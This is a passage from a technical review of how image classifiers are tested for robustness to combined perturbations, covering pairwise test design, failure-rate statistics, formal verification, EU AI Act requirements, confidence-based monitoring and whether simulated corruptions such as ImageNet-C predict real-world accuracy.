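Dai and Berleant (2021, final version 2022) were among the first to build a test around pairs of perturbations, in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*. They used 69 versions of a 500-image CIFAR-10 test set, combining salt-and-pepper noise with Gaussian noise or rotation, applied in both orders. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on clean images, images with one perturbation or images with two.

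Training with two perturbations made accuracy vary less across the 69 sets. The standard deviation averaged 1.4% of the mean, compared with 1.8% after training with one perturbation and 2.9% after training on clean images. Average accuracy did not improve (87.4%, 87.1% and 88.3%, in the same order). The paper also reports that the lowest accuracy rose sharply to 89.57%, but this must be a misprint because it exceeds the average. The published table gives about 85.4%, compared with 85.0% after training on clean images.

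Even the gain in stability is doubtful. One ResNet-50 scored between 81.7% and 82.2% on all 69 sets, from clean to the most heavily altered images. If the study counted ten yes-or-no decisions per image, one for each class, random guessing would score 82%. That network was probably guessing, so its steady score is not evidence of robustness. The averages also do not show how much the order of the perturbations mattered.

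*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on images with at most one of six corruptions and tested them on images with up to six at once. The 160 test combinations included all 30 ordered pairs. Training a network to give similar features for different corruptions of the same image helped only slightly. Adding a separate module to undo each corruption worked better, but this method requires information about which corruptions are present, which is usually unavailable for a deployed camera.

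### Testing fewer combinations

Three perturbations at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 6³ = 216 combinations if they are applied in a fixed order, or 916 if every order counts separately. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reduces the work by testing only single perturbations and pairs, which takes 90 tests plus one on clean images. A second model, trained on these results, predicts the results for the other 125 combinations.

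The evaluation covered five tasks, including German traffic signs with darkening, transmission errors, blur and overexposure. The average error over groups of combinations was below 7 percentage points, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier. The largest error was 10.9 points in the region where all three perturbations were strong. The method is accurate enough to find combinations worth examining further, but not to decide whether a classifier meets a 95% pass mark.

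A covering array is a smaller set of tests that includes every pair of levels at least once. Four perturbations with three levels have 81 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs (0 = none, 1 = mild, 2 = strong):

| Perturbation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blur | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
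| Noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Compression | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

These nine tests would miss a failure that occurs only when fog, blur and noise are all strong. *M³-Test* (2026) also warns that coverage depends on how the tester divides the conditions into factors. It therefore judges a reduced set of tests by the failures those tests find.

### Average, worst condition and failure probability

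Three measures can lead to different choices. Take two invented sign classifiers on a route with clear weather 90% of the time, rain 9% and fog 1%:

| Classifier | Clear | Rain | Fog | Average accuracy | Worst condition | Probability of a wrong speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 96% | 60% | 98.3% | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 98% | 96% | 85% | 97.7% | 85% | 0.4% |

Classifier A has the better average, while classifier B is better in fog. But A usually answers "unknown" when it cannot read a sign, so it reports fewer false speed limits than B. A team should choose its measure based on the harm that each kind of error causes.

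The lowest score across the tested conditions depends on how many conditions the team tries and how many images it uses for each, but unlike the average, it does not depend on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in each of 50 conditions. With 100 images per condition, the lowest score will typically be about 83% by chance. The team should therefore retest the worst condition with new images before drawing conclusions.

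Failure probability is the chance that a random case from the operating conditions leads to a defined failure. Estimating it requires sampling combinations of perturbations as often as they occur in those conditions. For example, rain often comes with dim light, so sampling the two independently would produce too few dark, rainy images.

### What 3,000 images without a failure prove

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit with 95% confidence:

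p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

If a test produces no failures in 3,000 draws, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With one failure the limit rises to 0.16%, and with three it rises to 0.26%. To show a rate below one in a million, a team would need about three million draws without a failure.

The limit holds only for the distribution the team sampled. If 2% of the 3,000 images show fog, only about 60 do, and a perfect score on those shows only that the failure rate in fog is below about 5%. The draws must also be independent, and a hundred video frames of the same sign are much closer to one independent draw than to a hundred.

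A small test can also reject a good classifier. If the pass mark requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a test of 3,000 images allows no failures. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.05% would pass only 22% of the time. With 30,000 images, the test could allow up to 20 failures, and the same classifier would pass about 92% of the time.

### Searching for bad cases

Random draws rarely produce unusual combinations, so testers also search for failures deliberately. The simplest search tries every point on a grid of settings. This is easy to repeat, but five perturbations with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations per image, and the search can miss failures that lie between grid points.

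An optimiser uses each result to choose the next setting. It can track the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier mislabels the image when the margin falls below zero. If slightly more blur lowers the margin, the optimiser tries more blur. The search must stay within the measured ranges, or it will probably return a black image.

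Wang, Lu and Cheng (2026), in *Robustness Assessment for Image Classification Systems to Combined Common Corruptions*, searched for corruption settings at which the label changes and measured how far the resulting images were from the clean image. When corruptions were combined, a smaller loss of image quality caused an error. Images that the classifier labelled with higher confidence generally needed more damage before the label changed.

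Extra information can make a search more efficient. In Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, a search program placed patches of noise mainly where they would most affect a robot's steering. Its median success rate was 70%, compared with 54% for an unguided search. The patches were artificial, so these figures do not measure how often dirt or rain would cause a failure.

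Some searches can run without correct labels by using a metamorphic test, which requires the model's answer to stay the same after a change that should not matter. DeepTest, a 2018 tool for networks that steer cars, used this test with changes such as blur, brightness, fog and rain. It allowed a small difference in the steering angle, since more than one angle can be safe, but a sign classifier should return exactly the same label. Like the flip rate, this test is only useful alongside a measure of accuracy.

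DeepTest also favoured images that activated new parts of the network. Later work, which *M³-Test* and Arif and colleagues both cite, found that activating more of a network does not necessarily reveal more errors. Any search is designed to find failures, so the number it finds is not a failure rate.

### Proofs over a whole range

A test at 80%, 100% and 120% brightness leaves the values in between unchecked, but formal verification can cover them all. The verifier takes the network's weights, one image, a formula for the perturbation with its permitted range, and a condition such as "the score for 'stop' stays the highest". It then proves that the condition holds across the range, finds a counterexample, or reaches the time limit without an answer.

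To reach a proof, a verifier calculates upper and lower limits for the values in each layer, but these limits are hard to keep tight. Suppose two pixels both have a value of 0.5, and a neuron subtracts one from the other. If brightness varies by up to 20% either way, both pixels change together and the result is always 0. A verifier that treats them as independent must allow for one being 0.6 while the other is 0.4, which gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer. To tighten the limits, the verifier can split the brightness range into smaller parts and prove each one separately, but this takes longer.

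Rotations are harder because a pixel can change from black to white and then to grey as an edge passes over it. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extend earlier work on rotations to camera movements in three dimensions. Their program calculates a pixel's value at several camera angles, then uses the fastest rate at which that value can change to calculate limits on the values in between. For example, if a pixel has the values 0.30 and 0.34 at angles 0.1 degrees apart and can change by at most 1 per degree, it cannot exceed 0.37 between them.

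The method uses perspective transformations, so it assumes a known lens. Unless the camera only turns, it also assumes a flat object, such as a traffic sign or a runway, with nothing moving in front of it. Durand and colleagues found systematic weaknesses to camera movement in networks from a verification competition. They also tested a classifier that checks whether a runway is visible.

Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on the range and the property being checked, as well as the number of weights. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checked a ResNet-18, a design with about 11 million weights, over brightness from 50% to 150% and vertical motion blur of 1 to 6 pixels, with each check taking less than a second. But the networks steered a car instead of classifying images, and the method represents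 driving scenes in compressed form, so these times don't directly apply to proofs about full photographs.

The benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition include VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights in its standard form, and a vision transformer. The time limits for all problems in one benchmark may total at most six hours (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A network's inclusion in a benchmark does not mean that verifiers can prove it robust to realistic fog or blur.

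A proof covers one image and does not extend to another photograph of the same sign. It also applies to the mathematical description of the network rather than to the software that runs it. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software. A team that ships an 8-bit version should verify that version, including its rounding.

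### What standards and the law require

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods and describes a process from setting goals to interpreting the results. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods, including how to state the property being checked and the range of inputs. Neither part sets a minimum accuracy for image classifiers, so the team has to justify its own pass mark.

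Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup systems. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The article doesn't list corruptions or set a numerical threshold.

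The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, Article 15 would apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text. Under the 2024 text, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

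### Monitoring after release

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The main obstacle is that nobody labels most of the images a deployed classifier receives. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) therefore monitors the classifier's confidence, which requires no labels or access to the network's internals.

The method has two main steps:

1. **Calibration.** While an expert confirms that conditions are normal, the program records the confidence for many images and sorts the values.
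2. **Batch testing.** During use, the program compares each new batch with the recorded values. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of images below each confidence level.

For example, if 50% of the calibration images had a confidence below 0.9, but 65% of a new batch do, the gap is at least 0.15. The program raises an alarm if the largest gap exceeds:

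threshold = √(−0.5 × ln(α ÷ 2) ÷ m)

Here m is the number of images in the batch and α is the accepted probability of a false alarm. With α = 1%, the threshold is 0.051 for 1,000 images and 0.163 for 100 images, so a gap of 0.15 triggers an alarm only for the larger batch.

A system that tests one batch per hour at α = 1% would give about seven false alarms a month. Lowering α to 0.01% raises the threshold for 1,000 images to only 0.070 and reduces false alarms to about one every 14 months. These figures hold only if the images are independent, so a fixed camera that records the same scene all day could give many more false alarms.

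Sun and Lampert simulated camera faults on 100,000 ImageNet test images and monitored five convolutional networks:

- **Blur** was reliably detectable in all five, and even weak blur noticeably changed the confidence values.
- **Sensor noise** with a standard deviation of 5 on the 0–255 scale was undetectable for VGG19 and NASNetAlarge, even with large batches. For NASNetAlarge, a standard deviation of 10 was almost undetectable too.
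- **Dead pixels** affected most networks when only 1% of pixels were black or white, but hardly changed NASNetAlarge's confidence at that level.
- **Wrong exposure** was detectable in four networks when the program halved the brightness values or their distance from white. NASNetAlarge showed no detectable change at this strength.

A missed fault can be harmless, because the classifier may still label the images correctly. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so it does not show which misses were harmful. An alarm can also have a harmless cause, such as a change in the kinds of objects in front of the camera.

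KS(conf) can detect a change in confidence in either direction, so it is more reliable than watching only for a fall in average confidence. NASNetAlarge classified every image of random black and white pixels as a "window screen", and was more confident on these images than on normal photographs.

Average thresholded confidence, a newer method that Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates accuracy itself. Suppose a classifier mislabels 8% of its labelled validation images. The method finds the confidence level that 8% of those images fall below, say 0.55. If 20% of later images fall below 0.55, it estimates that accuracy has dropped to 80%. An accuracy estimate is easier to compare with a pass mark than an alarm is, but the method fails when the classifier starts making errors with high confidence, as NASNetAlarge did.

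People therefore still need to label a random sample now and then. With 200 labelled images and an accuracy of 92%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

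## Whether simulated tests predict performance in use

A simulated test may correctly predict which classifier will do best in real conditions but not how much accuracy each one will lose, or the reverse. The table shows invented accuracy drops, in percentage points, for three classifiers in real fog and in two simulations of it.

| Classifier | Real fog | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
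| A | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| C | 20 | 11 | 12 |

Simulation 1 ranks the classifiers correctly but shows only about half of the accuracy they lose in use. Simulation 2 gets the average loss right but reverses the ranking. Simulation 1 could help a team choose a classifier, but it could badly mislead a team that has to promise a minimum accuracy.

The ranking of classifiers can also change with the strength of the perturbation, as in the earlier snow example. *CNS-Bench* also found such changes when it applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths. A tester who runs even a realistic simulation at the wrong strength can therefore choose the wrong classifier.

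### Effective robustness

Networks that do well on clean images usually do well on altered ones too. Two tests can therefore agree on a ranking just because some networks are better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed this effect with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test set − β(accuracy on the standard test set)

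Here β is the accuracy we would expect on the shifted set from an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues rescaled each accuracy a to ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) and fitted a line through the results of 78 networks with no special robustness training.

Suppose network A scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted one, and network B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary networks with the same standard accuracies typically score 69% and 82% on the shifted set, A's effective robustness is +6 points and B's is −6. B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, so effective robustness alone is a poor way to choose a classifier.

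A training method can raise a network's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a network's accuracy on the shifted set when the method is added.

### 204 models on synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The synthetic tests included 38 corruptions, images redrawn in artistic styles, and adversarial attacks. The natural tests used unmodified images: a new test set (ImageNetV2) collected to reproduce ImageNet's own, objects photographed in varied scenes (ObjectNet), video frames, and photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had mislabelled them.

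Among models with nonstandard training, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Clean accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly for models trained on ImageNet in the standard way.

Results on some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated more closely with results on the new datasets than the average over all corruptions did. But training on those two corruptions did not make networks substantially more robust on the new datasets, so the correlation does not prove a common cause.

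Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Training one network on 300 million images brought no improvement.

This study is good evidence that an average over many corruptions does not measure robustness in general, but weaker evidence about whether simulated corruptions predict robustness to real camera and weather effects. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs from a new collection, and there is no obvious reason why a network that classifies foggy images well should do better on them. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 also varied little between models, so there was little difference for any test to predict.

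The video tests resemble perturbations more closely, because they compare a frame with its neighbours and score the network on its worst result. On one of the two video collections, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50s' accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still the better choice.

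### Storefronts, clothes and blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disagreed with the conclusion that synthetic tests are poor predictors of performance under real shifts. They collected images in which they could vary one condition at a time, and tested whether data augmentation helped. Their methods included AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a training image, and DeepAugment, which passes the image through another network with scrambled weights and internal values.

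The storefront test used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 20 types of business in 200,000 Google Street View pictures. The pictures were all taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each further test set changed only the camera, the year or the country. The table shows the accuracy on each set.

| Training | Same conditions | Older camera | 2018 | 2017 | France |
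|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| AugMix | 73.4% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 44.6% |
| DeepAugment | 69.5% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 40.9% |

The older camera lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, and AugMix did not reduce this loss. With about 10,000 images per set, a difference of 1.2 points could arise by chance, so the camera's effect was barely measurable. Hendrycks and colleagues found no consistent visible difference between the cameras' pictures, so a larger hardware change might lower accuracy much more. Accuracy fell much more on pictures from France, where the buildings and shop designs look different, but this is a distribution shift and not a perturbation.

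Augmentation also helped little in a test on photographs of clothes, which varied the garment's size in the picture, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. The slight improvements from AugMix and DeepAugment were mostly in line with their gains under the training conditions.

The result was different for blur. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs of ImageNet objects from Flickr and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on the four types of simulated blur in ImageNet-C.

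| ResNet-50 training | Simulated blur | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26% | 28.4% |
| Speckle noise | 38% | 43.1% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection | 41% | 45.2% |
| DeepAugment | 45% | 45.8% |
| AugMix | 46% | 45.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 55% | 48.3% |

Simulated blur was a good guide to which training method was better, since the order is almost the same in both columns. The only swap in the table, between AugMix and DeepAugment, rests on a difference of 0.2 points, which is too small to be meaningful with 1,000 photographs. But the simulation was a poor guide to how much a method would help. Using both methods together gained 20 points on simulated blur and only 7 on real blur.

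The real photographs have no sharp counterparts, so nobody can calculate how much the blur itself reduced accuracy. They also show different scenes from the ImageNet-C images, which may explain part of the difference in gains.

The blur and ImageNetV2 results are compatible. Blurry photographs share a specific fault with the simulated images, while the pictures in ImageNetV2 do not.

### How AugMix works

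Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed the method to prepare a network for corruptions it has never met. For each training image, the program:

1. makes three altered copies, applying one to three random operations to each, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of brightness levels;
2. averages the three copies with random weights;
3. blends the result with the original, again with a random weight.

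Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 60, 120 and 200 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average of the copies is 106. If the original gets a weight of 0.4 and this average gets 0.6, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 106, or about 104. Blending lets the program use many different operations without making the object unrecognisable.

The program makes two such images and adds a penalty if the network's class probabilities for them differ from those for the original:

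loss = classification loss + λ × JS(p; p₁; p₂)

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the three sets of class probabilities, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if all three sets are identical and increases as they become more different.

To keep the test fair, the designers removed every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes to contrast and brightness, and added no noise or blur. This may not be enough, because if the program averages several copies of a picture shifted sideways by different amounts, the result looks much like motion blur.

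### ImageNet-C-bar: corruptions unlike the training

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested how much the resemblance between augmentations and corruptions matters. They described each alteration by the average change it causes in a trained network's internal features. They then measured the distance between an augmentation method and a corruption by taking 100,000 random samples of the augmentation and finding the gap between the corruption and the most similar sample.

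They used the closest sample because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between a network's error and the corruption's distance from its training operations was above 0.6. Networks therefore generally did better on corruptions that resembled their training, though brightness was an exception.

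To see what happens without the resemblance, they built ImageNet-C-bar. They created 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, and set the strengths so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors on the new test as on ImageNet-C. The new corruptions include sparkles, checkerboard patterns and waves. The table shows average error, with the improvement over standard training in brackets.

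| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% (3.1 points) | 55.7% (2.0 points) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% (8.8 points) | 56.6% (1.1 points) |
| AugMix | 49.2% (8.9 points) | 52.4% (5.3 points) |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% (17.1 points) | 48.3% (9.4 points) |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of each training image, did as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, it lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half of its own. AugMix cut the error on one type of noise from 68.6% to 43.2% but made almost no difference to the error on sparkles.

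Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error on ImageNet-C-bar, so it is not simply a harder test. But because its corruptions are also artificial, the results show how robustness transfers from one simulation to another, not to real cameras. In the recapture test described earlier, whose photographs are now in dispute, adding AugMix and DeepAugment slightly lowered accuracy.

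Recent methods can still improve results on one robustness test without improving them on another. When Yang and colleagues added their 2026 method to AugMix, the mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 72.8% to 68.1% on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8% to 75.4% on ImageNet-C-bar. A developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would have overestimated the progress.

### Simulated weather and real weather

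Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real weather directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, but for segmentation instead of classification. They tested models trained on Cityscapes on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

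| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The low figure for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The fog result is harder to explain. Simulated fog ignores distance, but so does simulated frost, which predicted performance in real fog better. Simulated snow predicted performance well although it looks different from real snow, so how realistic a simulation looks is a poor guide to how useful it is as a test.

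Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can reliably stand in for real ones when comparing models. That may be too strong, because the correlations do not control for clean accuracy. Some of the agreement probably exists because better models do better on both kinds of corruption. A correlation also does not measure whether the two kinds reduce accuracy by the same amount.

Simulated weather that looks real may still not predict how classifiers perform in real weather. *CrowdCC* calibrated its rain and snow against real images, but makes clear that this calibration does not test whether model rankings carry over to real weather.

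### The 2026 mapping study

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) examines programs that track a camera's movement and build a map from its video. Unlike a classifier, which can start afresh with each image, these programs carry errors from one frame to the next. But the study compares both simple and more structured simulations with real conditions, which few studies of classifiers do.

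The researchers made 115 altered versions of one recorded drive and compared two learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, by the error in the estimated camera path. The result depended on the kind of simulation:

- With ordinary image corruptions such as noise, blur and brightness, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons.
- With effects that use depth or a more physical model, such as fog, rain and low light, DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33.
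- With combinations such as rain and reduced contrast, DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in 14 of 15.

They then compared the combined effects with real drives. The table shows which system had the smaller error and by how much.

| Simulation | Simulated result | Real drive | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
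| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.9 m |

The structured rain and fog simulations preserved the order seen in real conditions, but the simple illumination change reversed it. Changing only brightness and contrast leaves out sensor noise, automatic exposure, headlights and the longer blur in dim light. These omissions could plausibly explain the reversal, but the study did not test this by adding the effects one at a time.

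Three real drives are also very little evidence. With two systems to rank, random guessing would get at least two of the three conditions right half the time. The real drives followed different routes from the simulated one, and each system ran once per condition. Thomas and colleagues therefore treat the results as comparisons of relative behaviour. They found that no simulation predicted the size of the real error.

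Stronger simulated perturbations did not always make the task harder. When simulated rain increased from level 1 to level 5, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112 to 88 metres.

### Models that have already seen the corruptions

ImageNet-C's corruptions are meant to be new to the network, and they mostly are if it was trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. But many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including grainy, blurred and heavily compressed ones.

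Li et al. searched LAION-400M, a web collection of this kind, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They also built their own test, LAION-C, which uses six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding the picture from tiny unrelated photographs or covering it with geometric shapes. They used CLIP's image features to measure how far each test was from LAION-400M. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

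Across 58 models, scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C levelled off, while scores on LAION-C still varied widely. LAION-C's distortions must have left some usable information in the images, because one large vision transformer improved after training on them, from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with image patches.

Two experiments support the idea that familiarity matters:

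- *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on a version of LAION that contained only natural images. The model did noticeably worse on drawings and other artistic renditions than CLIP trained on ordinary web data. This concerns style, however, and not corruptions.
- *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared models trained on real pictures with models trained on generated ones, which contain few camera faults. Under shot noise, CLIP kept 65% of its clean accuracy (44.1% out of 68.3%), while a version trained on generated images kept 36% (19.9% out of 55.1%). Generated pictures differ from real ones in other ways too, so the missing faults may not be the only reason.

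A more direct experiment would remove noisy and blurred pictures from a web collection and retrain the model. Results of that kind are hard to find, as are broad comparisons of simulated and real camera faults for current pretrained classifiers. For instance, Liu and colleagues used only simulated perturbations in their 2026 tests of CLIP and DINOv2.

An ImageNet-C score is still useful when a model has been trained on similar corruptions. A model that handles blur well because its training data included many blurred photographs should also handle similar blur from a customer's camera. But the score is no longer evidence that the model will handle corruptions it wasn't trained on. LAION-C tests that better, but no camera produces its distortions, and nobody has shown that a good LAION-C score predicts accuracy in rain.

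### The case for simulation and the case for real photographs

Simulation changes one thing at a time, so the tester knows the cause of any accuracy drop. A program can add fog to 50,000 photographs overnight, while a team with a camera may wait months for real fog and then has to label every picture. Simulation can also produce conditions that are too rare or dangerous to photograph. Despite their results, Taori and colleagues warn against using their work as a reason to stop research on synthetic robustness.

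Real photographs include effects that the designer of a simulation forgot or could not model, such as poor exposure when headlights confuse a camera's auto-exposure program. But several things usually change at once between sets of real photographs, as in the comparisons between hospitals and between wildlife cameras, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change. Photographing the same objects in both conditions removes most of this problem but takes more work.

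| Evidence | What a team can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated test only | This particular change harms the network by this much | Order and loss in real conditions |
| Simulation whose ranking matched real photographs | Which network is likely to do better in that condition | Size of the loss, and the ranking in other conditions |
| Real photographs of different scenes | Accuracy in the conditions photographed | How much of the loss the perturbation caused |
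| Real photographs of the same objects with and without the perturbation | Size and cause of the loss with that camera | Other cameras and stronger perturbations |

A sensible plan is to use corruptions that are easy to compute to look for weaknesses, examine the important ones with more physically realistic simulations, and check the results against real photographs. Thomas and colleagues recommend a similar sequence.

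A few hundred real photographs can be enough for the final check. Suppose a simulation predicts 85% accuracy in fog, but a classifier correctly labels only 76% of 400 different real signs photographed in fog. The 9-point gap is larger than the margin of error of about 4 points, so the simulation is too mild. The team can make the simulated fog thicker, but should then check it against new photographs, because it used the first 400 to adjust the settings.

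The same 400 signs can also test how two classifiers rank. Only the images that exactly one of them gets right help to rank them. If A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 14, A leads by 4 percentage points. Two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.
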